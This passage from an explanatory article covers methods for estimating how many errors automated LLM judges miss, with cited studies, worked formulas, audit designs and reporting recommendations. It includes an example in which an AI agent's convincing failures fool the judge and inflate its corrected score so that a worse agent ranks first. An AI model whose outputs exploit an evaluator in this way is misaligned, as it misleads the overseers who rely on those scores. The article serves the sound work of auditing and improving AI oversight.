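In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited both claims that an automated checker had flagged and claims it had cleared. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease, and a cheaper model compared each claim in the answers with passages from European treatment guidelines. Over repeated runs, the checker flagged 606 claims and cleared 14,274. The researchers examined every flagged claim and found that 284 (47%) were real errors.

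They also had a doctor review 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. These weren't a simple random sample. GPT-5.4 had re-judged 300 accepted claims and disputed 11 of them. The doctor read all 11, of which 3 were wrong, and a random 89 of the other 289, of which 2 were wrong. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives a miss rate of

(289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%.

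The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 6.7%, which corresponds to about 452 wrong claims among those accepted, with a range from 95 to 963. The unweighted rate would be 5%, about 1.6 times too high. (The paper says that pooling the groups would overstate the rate roughly threefold, which doesn't match its own figures.)

These results imply that the checker caught about 284 ÷ (284 + 452), or 39%, of the errors, and the interval for the misses gives a range of 23% to 75%. The paper's other recall figures are higher. Its four ways of retrieving guideline passages together caught all 59 distinct errors that the doctor had confirmed, but this result was guaranteed because the researchers had compiled those errors from flagged claims. Masimov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and added the review of accepted claims because of it.

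Disputed claims were wrong about 12 times as often as undisputed ones, but they were so rare that undisputed claims accounted for about two-thirds of the estimated misses. The interval may be too narrow because the same error can recur across runs. For example, two of the five errors the doctor found were the same wrong threshold in different answers.

### Correcting through the judge's error rates

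If a team already knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate how many items are faulty without having experts read a new sample. Teams mostly use this method to score AI systems. The judge accepts some of a system's answers as correct, and the team wants to know what share are really correct. Choi and colleagues start from the fact that accepted answers include both correct ones and wrong ones that fooled the judge:

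*q* = *s*θ + α(1 − θ).

Here θ is the true accuracy, *q* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, *s* is the share of correct answers it accepts, and α is the share of incorrect answers it accepts. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*q* − α) ÷ (*s* − α).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the 100,000-item example, the judge accepts 98% of the sound items and 30% of the faulty ones, which is 97.32% of all items. The estimated share of sound items is (97.32 − 30) ÷ (98 − 30) = 99%, which matches the true share. The formula adds no information about how often the judge misses faulty items, because that rate, 30%, is one of its inputs.

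Small errors in the two rates can have large effects. If the team believed that the judge accepted 98.5% of sound items instead of 98%, it would estimate 1,720 faulty items instead of 1,000. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Its approximate variance is

[*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *M* + θ²*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α) ÷ *n*₀] ÷ (*s* − α)²,

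where *M* is the number of automated verdicts, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that people labelled to measure the judge. Running the judge on more answers reduces only the first term. A judge that accepts correct and incorrect answers at similar rates makes all three terms larger, because the gap *s* − α in the denominator is small.

The method therefore often needs more human labels than checking a random sample of answers. Choi and colleagues had eight models each judge the answers of the other seven. The method reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Even these results were optimistic, because they left out the effort of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to label. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but would have needed about four times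 as many labels as direct checking. By the same calculation, the judge in the 100,000-item example would need about four and a half times as many.

### Error rates taken from escalated items

The formula fails if the judge's error rates come only from items that the cascade escalated. The judge accepted none of those items, so both acceptance rates are zero and the formula divides by zero.

Escalation by confidence can give a number, but not the right one. In the earlier example with 10,000 verdicts, 2,000 items were faulty and experts reviewed 2,300 low-confidence verdicts. If those included 600 correct flags, the rates would be as follows:

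| | All 10,000 items | The 2,300 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items that the judge accepted | 93.8% | 72.1% |
| Faulty items that the judge accepted | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Gap between the two | 68.8 points | 38.8 points |
| Estimated share of sound items | 80% | 120% |

The judge accepted 80% of all items. Combining that figure with the rates from the reviewed items gives an impossible estimate of 120%, which someone would probably notice. But software that caps estimates at 100% would hide the problem, and milder selection could give a wrong estimate that looked reasonable.

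Choi and colleagues require the labelled correct answers to be representative of all correct answers, and the labelled incorrect answers to be representative of all incorrect ones. A team can label equal numbers of each, but if it selects examples by the judge's verdict or confidence, it has to weight them to account for their chance of review.

### Error rates taken from another system

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If that condition held, a team could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model it tests.

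*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers. On biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was about 9 percentage points for Gemma and 38 for Qwen. Using one set of error rates for both models on these questions could put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

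Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact size of this bias for AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. If the judge's acceptance rates for a particular agent are really *s*ₐ and αₐ, but the team uses *s* and α, then in large samples

bias = [θ(*s*ₐ − *s*) + (1 − θ)(αₐ − α)] ÷ (*s* − α).

Suppose a team believes its judge accepts 98% of successes and 30% of failures. One agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks, but its failures are convincing and the judge accepts half of them. This biases its corrected score upward by 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ 0.68, or 2.9 points, to 92.9%. Another agent succeeds at 92% of its tasks, and the judge accepts the expected 30% of its failures, so its corrected score is 92%. The worse agent therefore ranks first.

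Real data suggest that a judge's error rates can differ by far more than this. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. They didn't rerun that analysis, and the length of the attempts may not have caused the drop.

In simulations with four agents, correcting every score with the same two error rates produced errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Randomly chosen human audits kept the bias below 0.3 points. The estimator for these audits is the doubly robust one used in medicine. It has an advantage here because the software sets each item's chance of review, so the part of the calculation that uses those chances is correct by design.

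The researchers also tried measuring the judge separately on 48 types of attempt. Even with 4,800 human labels, about a fifth of the attempts belonged to types without enough labels, and the average error was 7.7 points. Auditing a random 12% of the attempts reduced the average error to about 2 points. They don't report how many attempts they audited, so we can't compare how many labels the two methods need.

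### Audits that adapt as labels arrive

A uniform random audit uses many human labels on items whose answers were never in doubt. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a method called AAELI that adjusts the chances of review as labels come in. It uses the judges' scores and the human labels collected so far to estimate which items' human labels would be hardest to predict, and gives those items a higher chance of review. Every item keeps a minimum chance, and the weights are based on each item's chance of review at the time it was selected.

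Gao and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals remain valid no matter how often they are checked, so a team can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals don't allow this. Ameur and colleagues simulated recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every attempt, and the interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs.

The proof doesn't require the judges to be accurate or to make independent mistakes. Even if they all miss the same faults, human reviewers still have a known chance of seeing those faults, so shared errors make the audit less efficient but not invalid. Simulations with highly correlated judges, and with judges that all failed on the same 8% of items, were consistent with this. Choosing items on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse than choosing uniformly at random, which may also be a problem for cascades that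 use disagreement to decide which items an expert reviews.

The method also saved labels on three real datasets. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between pairs of AI answers, it needed about 870 human labels to estimate a model's agreement with those choices with an interval 10 points wide. The best competing method needed about 1,100. These audits were simulated by drawing random sequences of items from datasets for which the researchers already had all the labels.

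| Study | Proofs and derivations | Simulations | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Correction formula and the number of labels it needs | Audits of benchmark answers | Models' answers and their judgements of one another |
| Ameur and colleagues | Exact bias from reused error rates, and validity of random audits | Agents, judges and audits | Only the earlier analysis of web-browsing agents |
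| Gao and colleagues | Validity under adaptive review and shared judge errors | Correlated and failing judges | Three labelled datasets, replayed as random sequences |

AAELI assumes that the mix of items doesn't change and that human labels are correct. It was tested on quantities between 50% and 62%, and an interval 10 points wide would be useless for faults that affect 1% of items. It also estimates the share of faulty items, not the cascade's sensitivity. The platform can calculate sensitivity by dividing the 630 faults its experts confirmed by the estimated total number of faults. If the interval for the share of faulty items were 0.8% to 1.2%, there would be between 800 and 1,200 faults, and the sensitivity would be between 53% and 79%.

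### Errors that surface later

Some misses come to light without an audit, when a user complains or the company investigates an incident caused by an error. These resemble interval cancers but are a much weaker check. A cancer registry includes patients who never contact the screening programme, whereas a platform has no registry of its errors and depends on people to report them.

Screening programmes also follow everyone for a fixed period, whereas a complaint can arrive within minutes or after several years. A platform could set a fixed period by counting only complaints made within, say, 90 days of clearance and leaving out items cleared more recently than that. It would also have to keep a copy of what the judge saw, because an author can add a fraudulent link to a harmless post the next day, just as a tumour can start after a mammogram.

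The biggest difference is that many errors never cause anything like a symptom. A reader who believes a false medical answer has no reason to complain. If users report only 37 of the cascade's 370 misses, treating those 37 as the only misses would give a sensitivity of 630 ÷ 667, or 94%, instead of 63%. Fewer complaints would raise the figure further, as with Meta's proactive rate.

Using several reviewers doesn't solve this problem if nobody checks what they all rejected. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions by people and language models. Verification confirmed 316 eligible research records, but the recall calculation would leave out any record that every contributing workflow had missed.

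Appeals provide even less information about misses if only users whose posts were removed can file them, because every appeal then concerns a flagged item. These appeals can help the platform find false positives.

Errors that surface later still give a lower limit on the number of misses. With 37 confirmed complaints about cleared items, the platform's sensitivity is at most 94%. Complaints can also expose a new kind of fault that a small audit would probably not find. If the 97,320 items that the judge cleared include 20 posts from one fraud scheme, a random 1% sample has only about an 18% chance of including any of them.

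A platform could also compare two judges by randomly assigning items to them and counting later complaints. The MASAI trial made this kind of comparison using interval cancers. The method works only if users are equally likely to notice either judge's misses. A judge that catches blatant faults but misses subtle ones could halve complaints while reducing misses by less, because users are less likely to notice subtle faults.

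### What an accuracy report should state

A report should give review rates separately for flagged and cleared items at every tier of the cascade. It should explain how the platform chose items for review and whether the experts knew the earlier verdicts. It should give the number of misses that experts found among cleared items, since the precision of the estimate depends mainly on that number. If the estimate relies on a judge's error rates, the report should state which system's answers the team used to measure those rates. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* recommends also describing the model version, the prompts and the rules for passing items on, since changing any of these can change what the cascade misses.

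The confidence interval should reflect how the platform sampled the cleared items and any uncertainty in the judge's error rates. For the example cascade, the platform could report an estimated sensitivity of 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 83%. It would add that experts found 630 faults by reading all 1,026 escalated items, 7 in a random 10% of the items that crowd workers cleared, and 3 in a random 1% of those that the judge cleared. Without the two samples of cleared items, it would have to report the sensitivity as unknown.
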